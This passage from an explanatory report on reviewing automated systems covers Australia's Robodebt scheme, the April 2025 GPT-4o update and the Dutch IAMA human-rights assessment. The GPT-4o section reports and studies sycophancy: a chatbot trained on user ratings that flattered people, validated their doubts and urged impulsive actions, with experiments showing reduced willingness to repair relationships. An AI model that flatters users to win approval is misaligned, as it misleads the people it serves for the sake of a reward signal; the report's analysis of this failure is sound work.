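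The legal warning reappeared in a February briefing for ministers. Extracts in *Justice for Robodebt* show that officials told them the policy department had advised that the law would have to change. Morrison agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. Changing the law would have been difficult, because parliament would have had to rewrite, years later, the rules under which people had already received their benefits. Whitecross had privately called the problem "pretty fatal". By 3 March officials had instead written a cabinet submission that did not mention averaging, stated that no legislation was needed, and falsely claimed that income would be assessed in the same way as before. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

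Officials consulted no outside organisation with an interest in welfare. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations about putting the idea forward without testing it with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Ryman shared these reservations but felt short of time. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports an instruction that the payments department would develop the proposal alone, without the policy department. It also reports that when a colleague sent the policy department some figures in October 2014, Withnell complained that they had "given away control".

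An outside group could probably have spotted the flaw. In December 2016, three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister about the errors that averaging was causing. It did not need internal documents to identify those errors.

In the department's own pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people got in touch after receiving a letter, so officials could have predicted that the software would average most people's income by default. They launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and were soon sending 20,000 notifications a week.

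### Court rulings, refunds and findings up to 2026

By early 2017 newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have dropped or drastically revised the scheme then, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, and the department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft opinion that nobody finalised.

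Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November, the government agreed to a court declaration to the same effect in the *Amato* case and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

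The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In The New Daily (2023), the minister Bill Shorten put the number of victims at 433,000, which presumably includes people who had not yet paid. By September 2019 the scheme had cost $606 million to run and had collected $785 million, so the refunds left it with a net loss. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement worth about $1.8 billion, mostly made up of the refunds and cancelled debts. The claimants later sought to reopen the settlement because of misconduct that the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval.

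In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell intentionally misled policy department staff who were preparing the cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the policy department, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

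### Reviewing a data source

Officials could have found the flaw at the scoping stage by asking a few questions about each of the two records. The answers come from the inquiries.

| Question | Annual pay, from the tax office | Fortnightly earnings, from Centrelink |
|---|---|---|
| What does the field measure? | Gross pay from one employer | Earnings as the recipient reported them |
| Over what period? | Whatever period the employer entered, up to a whole financial year | One Centrelink fortnight, which may not match a pay period |
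| Why did someone collect it? | To assess annual income tax | To set that fortnight's benefit |
| Who or what is missing? | The fortnights in which the person earned the money | Payslips to back up the report, which the department's website advised people to keep for only six months |

The tax office taxes the year as a whole, so it does not matter for tax if an employer enters July to June for someone who left in December. The same dates can be useless for calculating the fortnightly income on which benefits depend. A routine check for errors or empty fields would still have passed the data, because they were adequate for tax.

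A team should also ask whether the law allows the proposed use, because it may allow one use of the same data but not another. Australian agencies had compared tax and benefit records for decades to decide whom to investigate, and the *Amato* declaration concerned the further step of treating an average as proof of a debt. A team should therefore tell its lawyers exactly what it will do with each record, from receiving the data to sending someone a letter. This would have exposed other gaps in Robodebt. The Royal Commission found no sign that officials had considered what legal power they had to demand information from recipients, or what justified the 10% penalty.

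The last question is what should happen when two records disagree. The person may have under-reported their income or earned the money before they claimed, or the software may have counted one employer twice because its name differed between the records, which did happen. Under the old procedure, a compliance officer looked for the explanation. Robodebt left that to the recipient, sometimes five years later, and treated a failure to reply as agreement. Some recipients had moved house and never saw the letter, and others had worked for businesses that no longer existed.

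A team can also test its rule for resolving mismatches before building anything. Officers in the payments department had investigated thousands of mismatches by hand each year, and the department had their files. It could have taken a sample in which employers had supplied fortnightly pay, recalculated each debt by averaging, and counted how many people would have received a wrong demand. The 13% increase that staff calculated compared total debts, so debts that were too high and too low partly cancelled out. The share of individuals with a wrong debt could therefore have been much larger.

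No single profession can answer all of these questions. A data analyst can see that a field holds annual figures, but someone at the tax office is more likely to know how carelessly employers fill in the dates, and a Centrelink officer would know why former recipients do not answer letters. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends genuine consultation with frontline staff during the design of new programmes, and with the main advocacy bodies before any project that changes the social security system.

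### Putting the answers in writing

The best-known format for recording such answers is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021. They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains and leaves out, how and over what period they collected it, how they cleaned it, which uses do and do not suit it, and who will maintain it. Later users can then check whether the data suits a new purpose. The EU's AI Act and the Dutch government's IAMA assessment, both discussed later, also make teams examine their assumptions about their data.

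People tend to complete the easy parts of dataset documentation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section the platform suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Dataset creators wrote most about what the data contained and how they were structured, and least about what to consider before using them, the part that would matter most in a case like Robodebt. The researchers checked whether sections were filled in, not whether the text was accurate, and they studied publicly shared datasets rather than government records.

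A datasheet for the tax records would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because everyone involved already knew that the figures were annual. In a draft briefing from January 2015, the payments department noted that the tax office had income only by the year, and presented the duty to assess it by the fortnight as a cumbersome constraint. But officials never had to write down the further assumption that dividing the annual figure by the number of fortnights would give a person's actual income in each fortnight.

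The Royal Commission recommended that officials who propose a measure to recover welfare overpayments document the basis for their assumptions and the sources of their data, and give both to the finance department to test. Unlike a datasheet, which describes a dataset for any future user, this record would be used to justify one particular use of the data to officials responsible for questioning the savings. If Withnell's department had written that $1.2 billion depended on counting people who were on benefits for only part of the year, a finance official would have had good reason to ask how the department knew that those people owed anything.

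### Why expert advice did not stop it

The government had the expertise to recognise Robodebt's main flaw, although the scheme is often cited as a warning about automation without expertise. Mason identified the flaw within a week of receiving the question, and Whitecross explained it directly to the manager responsible. Adding an ethicist or a human-rights lawyer to the team might have achieved no more than they did, because the officials who most needed the advice had reasons not to want it. Averaging produced the savings, so a correct objection to it also called the budget figure into question.

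A busy official in the payments department might honestly have thought the proposal was arguably lawful. Compliance officers had used averaging for more than 30 years when they could not get fortnightly details, and few people had complained. Ryman relied on this precedent in his reply to the policy department, and staff had found a section of the Social Security Act that they thought allowed averaging. The formal legal advice, which took from 31 October to 18 December to obtain, was also weak, consisting of one sentence hedged with "may not". But officers had reserved averaging for cases where a full investigation had failed, and the proposal was to use it instead of an investigation. Anyone who thought the proposal was lawful could also easily have checked by sending the lawyers the question that Ryman held back.

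Correct legal advice can therefore have no effect. In this case the policy department was slow to share the advice, the payments department did not ask the lawyers the question that mattered, and nobody had to show the advice to the cabinet committee that made the decision. To address the last of these problems, several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and any legal advice on that point to go to the ministers and agencies that receive the proposal. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to the budget process are now in place.

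These rules would have made the March 2015 submission much harder to write. They might not have stopped the scheme, because Morrison had already read in February that the law would need to change, and he did not check whether it had. A stronger safeguard would let someone who is not responsible for the savings, such as the government's chief lawyer, withhold approval until the legal question is answered. Holmes was cautious about how much any reform could achieve, writing in her preface that the outcome would depend on whichever government was in office, "because culture is set from the top down".

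## GPT-4o: a chatbot trained on its users' approval

The care-management score and Robodebt each served one purpose, so an expert could compare what the system calculated with what the organisation needed to know. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, helps people with matters as different as spreadsheets and divorces, and no single record shows whether an answer helped. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' ratings of its answers. The updated model flattered people and, by the company's account, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and later, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

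### How a reward signal shapes a model

OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of ideal answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and several reward signals score its answers. Over many rounds, training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The objective is a weighted mixture of signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reasoned that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a sensible reason to read the ratings, but training on them makes approval a proxy for benefit, much as cost had been a proxy for need. It requires the stronger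 assumption that the answers people approve of most are the ones that help them most.

Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he will quit his job to sell candles, although he has no savings. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the older signals and a flattering one scores 0.6. Users prefer flattery, so the frank reply scores only 0.5 on the approval signal, while the flattering one scores 0.9. The frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if approval has 20% of the weight, but loses by 0.72 to 0.68 if approval has 40%. These figures are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar shift, in which the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

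Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how this happens in an idealised version of the standard method. The trained model gives reply *y* with a probability proportional to *p*(*y*) × e^(*βr*(*y*)), where *p*(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving that reply, *r*(*y*) is the reply's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. If the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting it, the trained model agrees 54% of the time with *β* = 1 and 76% with *β* = 2. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, training with *β* = 2 would raise that to about 7%, so agreement rises by more percentage points when the model was already undecided.

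They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop agreement rising above its starting level. In the example the penalty is one point, and the model stays at 30%. This prevents training from making the problem worse but does not remove any flattery that was already there.

The mathematics concerns rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the weights it used, so nobody outside the company can check how closely GPT-4o fits. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have been enough to cause the shift. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift. This is weaker evidence than in the care-management study, where researchers changed only the label.

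### The evidence before release

OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In small A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like it. But some expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

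The A/B tests could not have shown whether the model helped users, because they measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which mostly reflect user approval. A model trained to win approval should do well on such tests whether or not it helps anyone. The cost score's accuracy figures had the same weakness.

The testers were better placed to notice a problem, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests before deployment tracked it either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's rules discouraged the behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Outside researchers had also published relevant evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for well-being,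 calls sycophancy a predictable failure and cites studies going back to 2023.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few expert testers had misgivings. It released the model, mainly because the users who had tried it were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' warning reached the people deciding, unlike the specific legal objection that Robodebt's managers received and withheld. But the warning was vague, and all the numbers supported release. A sycophancy test would have given the testers a measurement to support their concern.

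The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in those few days.

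OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Almost all of these measures improve the inspection of a finished model. OpenAI addressed the objective most directly in its first account, where it said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

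### Does approval measure benefit?

Testing this assumption requires measuring what people like separately from how it affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other disapproved of the user's actions.

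On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. Across the three experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. Some described a chatbot that had only echoed their views as objective or fair.

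In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. The effects on judgement were larger in these experiments. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

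These results come close to directly refuting the idea that users' approval of a chatbot reflects how much it benefits them, at least for advice about conflicts. The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show how many friendships suffered. And because the alternative chatbot disapproved of the user, part of the difference may come from its criticism rather than from the other version's flattery.

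*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. People who used the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory. They detected no change in the time people spent with others.

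In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose which to continue with. 54.6% of them chose the flattering style, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging style were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

The three-week trial also casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction. Throughout the trial, people found the flattering chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. A company that asked for their feedback after three weeks, rather than immediately, would still have concluded that flattery was working. The negative effects appeared only in people's answers about others, which a chatbot company has little reason to collect.

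Users do not want unlimited flattery, however. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, that were instructed differently. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the uninstructed one. The two deliberately sycophantic versions did no better than the uninstructed one.

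People may have disliked the accurate version's manner and might have accepted the same corrections from a warmer one. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two explanations, and they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's help, and the final drafts were about equally good with either version. Candour therefore reduced approval of the chatbot somewhat without producing a measurable benefit, though the emails may have been too easy to reveal one.

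*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy does less harm than people fear. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions in ten of thirty tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices or sharing with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who started on opposite sides, those who talked to the chatbot finished 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

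When a task had a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think users get useful information from the advice and allow for its bias. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, the convergence weakened, and people found the chatbot less useful and enjoyable.

These findings can be reconciled. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a critical chatbot. Biased advice can be better than none and still worse than honest advice. A chatbot can also use facts to correct a person's first impression of an investment, but it has no independent facts about a quarrel when it is given only one side. Users probably do disapprove of extreme flattery and useless answers, but their approval is a poor guide to whether a chatbot should challenge someone who is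 wrong, which is where a model trained on approval most needs guidance.

Users also have trouble recognising a bad answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. One participant did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed the quality of their own questions. Another dismissed the less sycophantic chatbot's correct explanation of their mistake and later rated that chatbot's reliability as low. If these two participants had been able to give thumbs-down ratings, the only one might well have gone to the chatbot that gave the correct explanation.

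### The expert council on well-being

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) announced a council of outside specialists in fields including psychology, child development, cognitive neuroscience, public health, digital mental-health treatment and human-computer interaction. The council began with eight members, and by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reported criticism that no member specialised in suicide prevention, although a court case had already linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

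The council's role is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. An earlier post, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, adds that the council will help measure well-being, which could in principle lead to a better reward signal. But the announcement doesn't give the council power to stop or delay a release, and OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI promises regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but the announcement doesn't require staff to consult the council at any particular stage of development, or to show its members a proposed reward signal before training starts.

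OpenAI gives parental controls as an example of how it used the advice. Individual experts helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. Their advice was useful, but it concerned how to carry out a plan the company had already chosen.

In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on "adult mode", a planned option for erotic conversations. The members objected unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get round the age checks. OpenAI kept working on the mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which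 also drew on the Journal's reporting. At one point, OpenAI's age-checking system was mistaking about 12% of under-age users for adults.

OpenAI later postponed the feature, and in September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date. The council may have contributed to the delay, but so may the faulty age checks, which would have justified waiting even if every adviser had approved. Whatever caused the delay, OpenAI had asked for advice on a project already under way and remained free to continue after a unanimous objection. These events do not show whether the council has changed what OpenAI rewards in training.

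Naveed and Fain found that a later model, GPT-5.4-mini, sided with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time without special instructions, on tests where a neutral model would score about 50%. This is indirect evidence that the tendency persisted after the 2025 update. They tested one small model outside the ChatGPT app, so the result may not describe what most users see.

Models have become better at handling mental-health emergencies. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear requests, such as role-play about suicide. Many things changed between the older and newer models, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one group of advisers.

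### Reviewing objectives without a single use

An assessor of the care-management score could ask what hospitals would do with it, but nobody can list everything that people will do with ChatGPT. The Dutch IAMA assessment faces the same difficulty with general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it was seeing more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, when such advice had not been a primary focus. A scoping review in 2024 might have concentrated on coding and homework and missed personal advice, the use for which flattery matters most.

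Reviewers also need to see all the signals and their weights. If they examined the thumbs-up signal alone, they could find it informative and approve it, as OpenAI's staff in effect did. In the candle-seller example, the outcome changes when approval passes a third of the total weight. Reviewers would have to check the mixture again after each update, because any new signal reduces the relative influence of the old ones. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

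Part of the earlier method still works. A team proposing to train on ratings could write down its oracle question, perhaps "Will this person be glad next month that they followed this answer?", and list the people whose thumbs-up would not match the answer to it. The list would include people in the middle of a quarrel and people with a delusion or a bad business plan. A psychologist with no knowledge of reinforcement learning could have named them, and OpenAI would have known from the list which conversations to test. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require behavioural audits of this kind before release.

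Developers can reply that they already put the objective in a form outsiders can review. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and an ethicist or a clinician can object to a passage before the company trains the next model on it. This is an advantage over Robodebt, where officials left the central assumption out of the cabinet submission. A written specification can also cover uses that nobody has listed, since a rule against flattery applies whether a user asks about candles or a divorce.

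The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so reviewers who read it would have been satisfied. But the reward signals pushed the model towards sycophancy, and no test before release compared those signals with the Spec. Reviewers of a specification therefore have to ask, for each rule, which signal rewards the behaviour and which test would show that it is missing.

OpenAI has since built such a test for one sensitive area. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a public set of realistic mental-health conversations that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covering everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Outsiders can examine its standards and run it on a new model before release. The test is still a proxy, because it scores the reply and not what happens to the person who reads it, but it draws on knowledge that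 a user in distress may not have when rating a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

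## The Dutch IAMA: an assessment run as a series of meetings

Someone in each organisation had seen the risk before Robodebt and the GPT-4o update went ahead, but no procedure required the team to discuss it and record an answer. The Dutch government has such a procedure, the Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms, or IAMA after its Dutch title. A project team works through its questions in a few meetings before advising whether to use a system.

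Utrecht University developed the IAMA for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the second version, released in February 2026. Their companion guide, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), explains the questions. The IAMA covers high-risk AI systems and any other algorithm that has direct legal consequences for people or influences how the government classifies them. This includes algorithms that apply simple fixed rules, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt. The questions come in five parts, called Why, What, How, Human rights and Closing.

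### The goal comes before the technology

Suppose a Dutch municipality wants software to pick out the benefit claimants who need extra help finding a job. The team first describes the problem the software should solve, then names a main goal and any sub-goals. Gerards and colleagues want goals specific enough to check later, with numbers where possible. They consider "protecting national security" too vague by itself, and would add something like mapping indicators of terrorism risk at particular locations. Saving money is an acceptable goal if the team says so, for example by stating that it aims to need four fewer full-time staff next year.

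Most projects have several goals, so the team also ranks them. The municipality might want to get more people into lasting work, shorten the wait for a job coach, and spend less on benefits. These goals can conflict, because the quickest way to show savings may be to coach people who are already close to finding a job. If Robodebt's officials had ranked their goals, they would have had to say whether the main one was correct payments or $1.2 billion in savings.

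The team then lists up to six public values that the system could promote and up to six that it could harm. Next, it checks whether the EU's AI Act bans the system outright. If so, the assessment ends. If the system will affect people's lives or freedom, the team must also find a clear legal basis for the task the system performs, and without one the organisation may not use the system.

In version 1, this legal question covered the legal basis of the algorithm and of the decisions that would follow from it, whereas in version 2 it is whether the algorithm carries out a legal task and on what basis. Robodebt's officials could have answered the version 2 question by citing their power to recover overpayments, without mentioning averaging. A later question about other relevant laws might still have exposed the problem, but only if the lawyer knew exactly how the software would calculate a debt.

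At the end of Part 1, the team records who is responsible for developing, using and maintaining the system, who is ultimately accountable for it, and how the organisation could abandon it. Gerards and colleagues ask for this exit strategy, which can be a rough outline, because an organisation can get so deep into a project that there seems to be no way back.

These questions come first because the team needs the answers in the later parts, where it has to say whether another type of system would suit the goal better, how likely this one is to achieve it, and whether the organisation could achieve it without an algorithm. If the team has written only "better service for job-seekers", the goal is too vague to judge the alternatives by.

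### Rules, data and what staff do with the output

In part 2 the team describes the proposed algorithm, lists the alternatives, and explains why this type suits the goals best. If the team doesn't yet have even a rough idea of the type of algorithm, it pauses the assessment until it does. An organisation can therefore answer the Why questions before designing an algorithm, but it needs at least an outline proposal for the rest.

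For a system that follows fixed rules, the team explains how people arrived at the rules and what assumptions and biases the rules contain. If Robodebt's team had done this honestly, they would have exposed the assumption behind averaging.

For a system that learns from data, the team names the data sources and judges whether they are good enough for this use, whether they represent the people the organisation will use the system on, and whether all of them are necessary. The guide warns about proxies that seem logical but introduce bias. If an organisation estimates someone's risk of becoming unfit for work from interruptions in their employment, women will get higher scores, partly because they take longer leave when they have children. The municipality could make a similar mistake, because its records may show when people stopped receiving benefits but not why. Some of them will have moved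 away or started living with a partner who earns enough for both.

No question in Version 2 requires the team to name a learning model's target variable and compare it with the goal. The questions cover assumptions in hand-written rules and in the input data, but not in the label. The guide does explain that the data must be the right proxy for whatever the team wants to identify, so a careful team may make this comparison anyway. But the developers of the care-management score could truthfully have described their cost records as complete, reliable and representative without questioning whether cost was the right target. A team can close this gap by adding the oracle question described earlier.

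In Part 2, the team also chooses how to measure the system's quality, decides how good it must be, and works out how its errors would affect people. In one of the guide's examples, software checks whether people have paid their fines by looking for a reference number in one field of the bank transfer. Anyone who types the number in the comments field instead appears not to have paid. Gerards and colleagues want teams to think about such errors in advance because staff may never see them once the system is running. An official who receives only the files the software has selected does not find out which ones it missed.

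Part 3 covers how people will use the output. The team describes which decisions depend on it, whether staff can depart from it, how staff and affected people can report problems, and how the organisation will prevent the system from gradually being used for other purposes. The team also considers effects on other processes. For example, Dutch municipalities introduced cars that scan number plates to check parking, but the scanners could not recognise a disabled person's parking card behind the windscreen. Municipalities then set up databases, each with its own rules, in which card holders had to register their number plates. This moved the paperwork from the municipality to disabled drivers, some of whom now have to register in every place they visit. Checking how accurately the scanners read number plates would not have revealed this problem.

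The team then lists the people the system could help or harm, and records whether they have a say in it and whether they can opt out. The last question in this part is whether anyone has a concern that the team has not yet discussed enough.

### Weighing the effect on rights

In Part 4, the team brainstorms which rights the system could harm or protect, then keeps those the system would realistically affect. According to Gerards and colleagues, algorithms almost always affect equal treatment, data protection and procedural rights, such as a person's ability to challenge a decision. They suggest adding one or two others that fit the subject. For the municipality's software, these would include the right to enter into working relationships.

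A lawyer then checks whether legislation or case law already settles the matter. If data-protection law requires a separate impact assessment, the team does it and adds the main answers to the IAMA. If the law gives a clear answer on every right that the system would harm, the team skips to the closing part. Otherwise, the team estimates how serious the interference is, based on how close the affected interest is to the core of the right and how far the system restricts it.

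The guide illustrates this with two examples. An app that suggests quieter cycle routes through a city influences people's choices, but the interference is light because the choice of route is far from the core of privacy and cyclists can ignore the advice. The interference is serious when an algorithm uses data about people's sexual behaviour to decide who may give blood. Giving blood is only moderately important as an aspect of privacy, but sexual identity is at its core, and anyone the algorithm rejects cannot donate at all. Unequal treatment on grounds such as sex, religion or disability nearly always counts as serious, and unequal treatment on grounds of race is almost never justifiable.

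The more serious the interference, the more evidence the team needs. The team can accept a lot of uncertainty about whether the cycling app reduces crowding, but it must investigate thoroughly whether the blood-donor algorithm makes blood safer and whether something less intrusive would work. A questionnaire about sexual behaviour would be about as intrusive as the algorithm, but a reliable laboratory test would be better, even if it cost somewhat more.

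If the municipality's software gave less help to disabled people, the team would need good evidence that the software directs coaching to people who benefit from it, and that a short interview with every claimant would not work as well. As the school counselling example showed, an accuracy score cannot provide this evidence, so many teams will not have it.

The team decides twice whether using the system is reasonable, first after considering how effective it is likely to be, and again after considering alternatives, possible adjustments and the remaining risks. If the answer is no either time, Gerards and colleagues tell the team to stop part 4 and start planning again.

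### The advice and the decision

In the closing part, the team lists the interests the system would serve and those it would harm, including costs to the organisation and harm that does not amount to a violation of rights. It estimates how much each interest matters and how likely the system is to deliver the expected benefits. Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can do this entirely rationally, because cost savings, privacy and environmental damage cannot be measured on the same scale. The team then writes its advice on whether to use the system and under what conditions, and explains why the result would balance the interests reasonably.

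The advice goes to the official or politician responsible for the subject, who makes the final decision. They also receive a list of the risks that would remain with every planned safeguard in place, and must deliberately accept or reject them. The completed document can later serve as a record of why the organisation went ahead.

A negative result does not always end the project. The organisation must not use a system if the AI Act bans it, if it lacks a required legal basis, or if nobody can take proper responsibility for it. In other cases, the organisation can change the system, add safeguards or choose an alternative, and then answer the questions again. The team cannot stop the project, and the IAMA does not prevent the responsible official from rejecting the team's advice. But the official would have to do so knowingly, unlike the cabinet committee that approved Robodebt.

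### Who takes part, and when

The team must include at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. Gerards and colleagues recommend four to seven people in the same room, led by a moderator who has no stake in the project. They also want at least two people who understand the technology, so that the others do not have to rely on one person's account of it.

The guide's table of roles adds an ethics adviser (if the organisation has one), a domain expert who knows the field in which staff will use the system, any outside developer, the client who commissioned the system, the head of information security, and outsiders such as an interest group. The table rates each role as essential, desirable or optional for each of the first four parts, though Gerards and colleagues intend it only as an indication. Matching the roles to the questions gives roughly this division of work:

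| Part | What the team has to establish | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Why | The real problem, the main goal, the values at stake and the legal basis | Client, project leader, domain expert, ethics adviser, lawyer |
| What | Where the rules and data come from, and which errors matter | Data scientists, outside developer, domain expert, privacy and security officers |
| How | What staff will do with the output, and whom it will affect | Domain expert, future users, affected people or their representatives |
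| Human rights | Which rights the system affects, and whether the law allows it | The whole team for the brainstorm, then a lawyer who can research fundamental rights |

The IAMA does not require affected people to take part, but they or their representatives can join the meetings or comment separately. For this, the guide suggests using the stakeholder involvement method from HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment.

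The suggested timetable has a two-hour session for parts 1 and 2, and another for part 3 and the brainstorm about rights. The lawyer then does the legal research, and the team meets for a final hour to finish part 4 and write its advice. The guide also allows for six hours in total, and recommends a week or two between sessions. During each session someone types the answers on a shared screen so everyone can agree on the wording before moving on. If the team cannot answer a question, it notes what to find out and who will do it. Gerards and colleagues advise against starting just before a delivery deadline, and want the team to do the work while it can still change the system.

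Having the lawyer at the meetings is a safeguard, because a lawyer who has spent four hours hearing what a system will do can raise questions that nobody asked. Robodebt's lawyers answered only the questions that managers chose to send them. However, the guide allows a privacy officer to fill this role, and the safeguard is weaker if the project leader picks someone who knows only data-protection law.

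### Fifteen pilots

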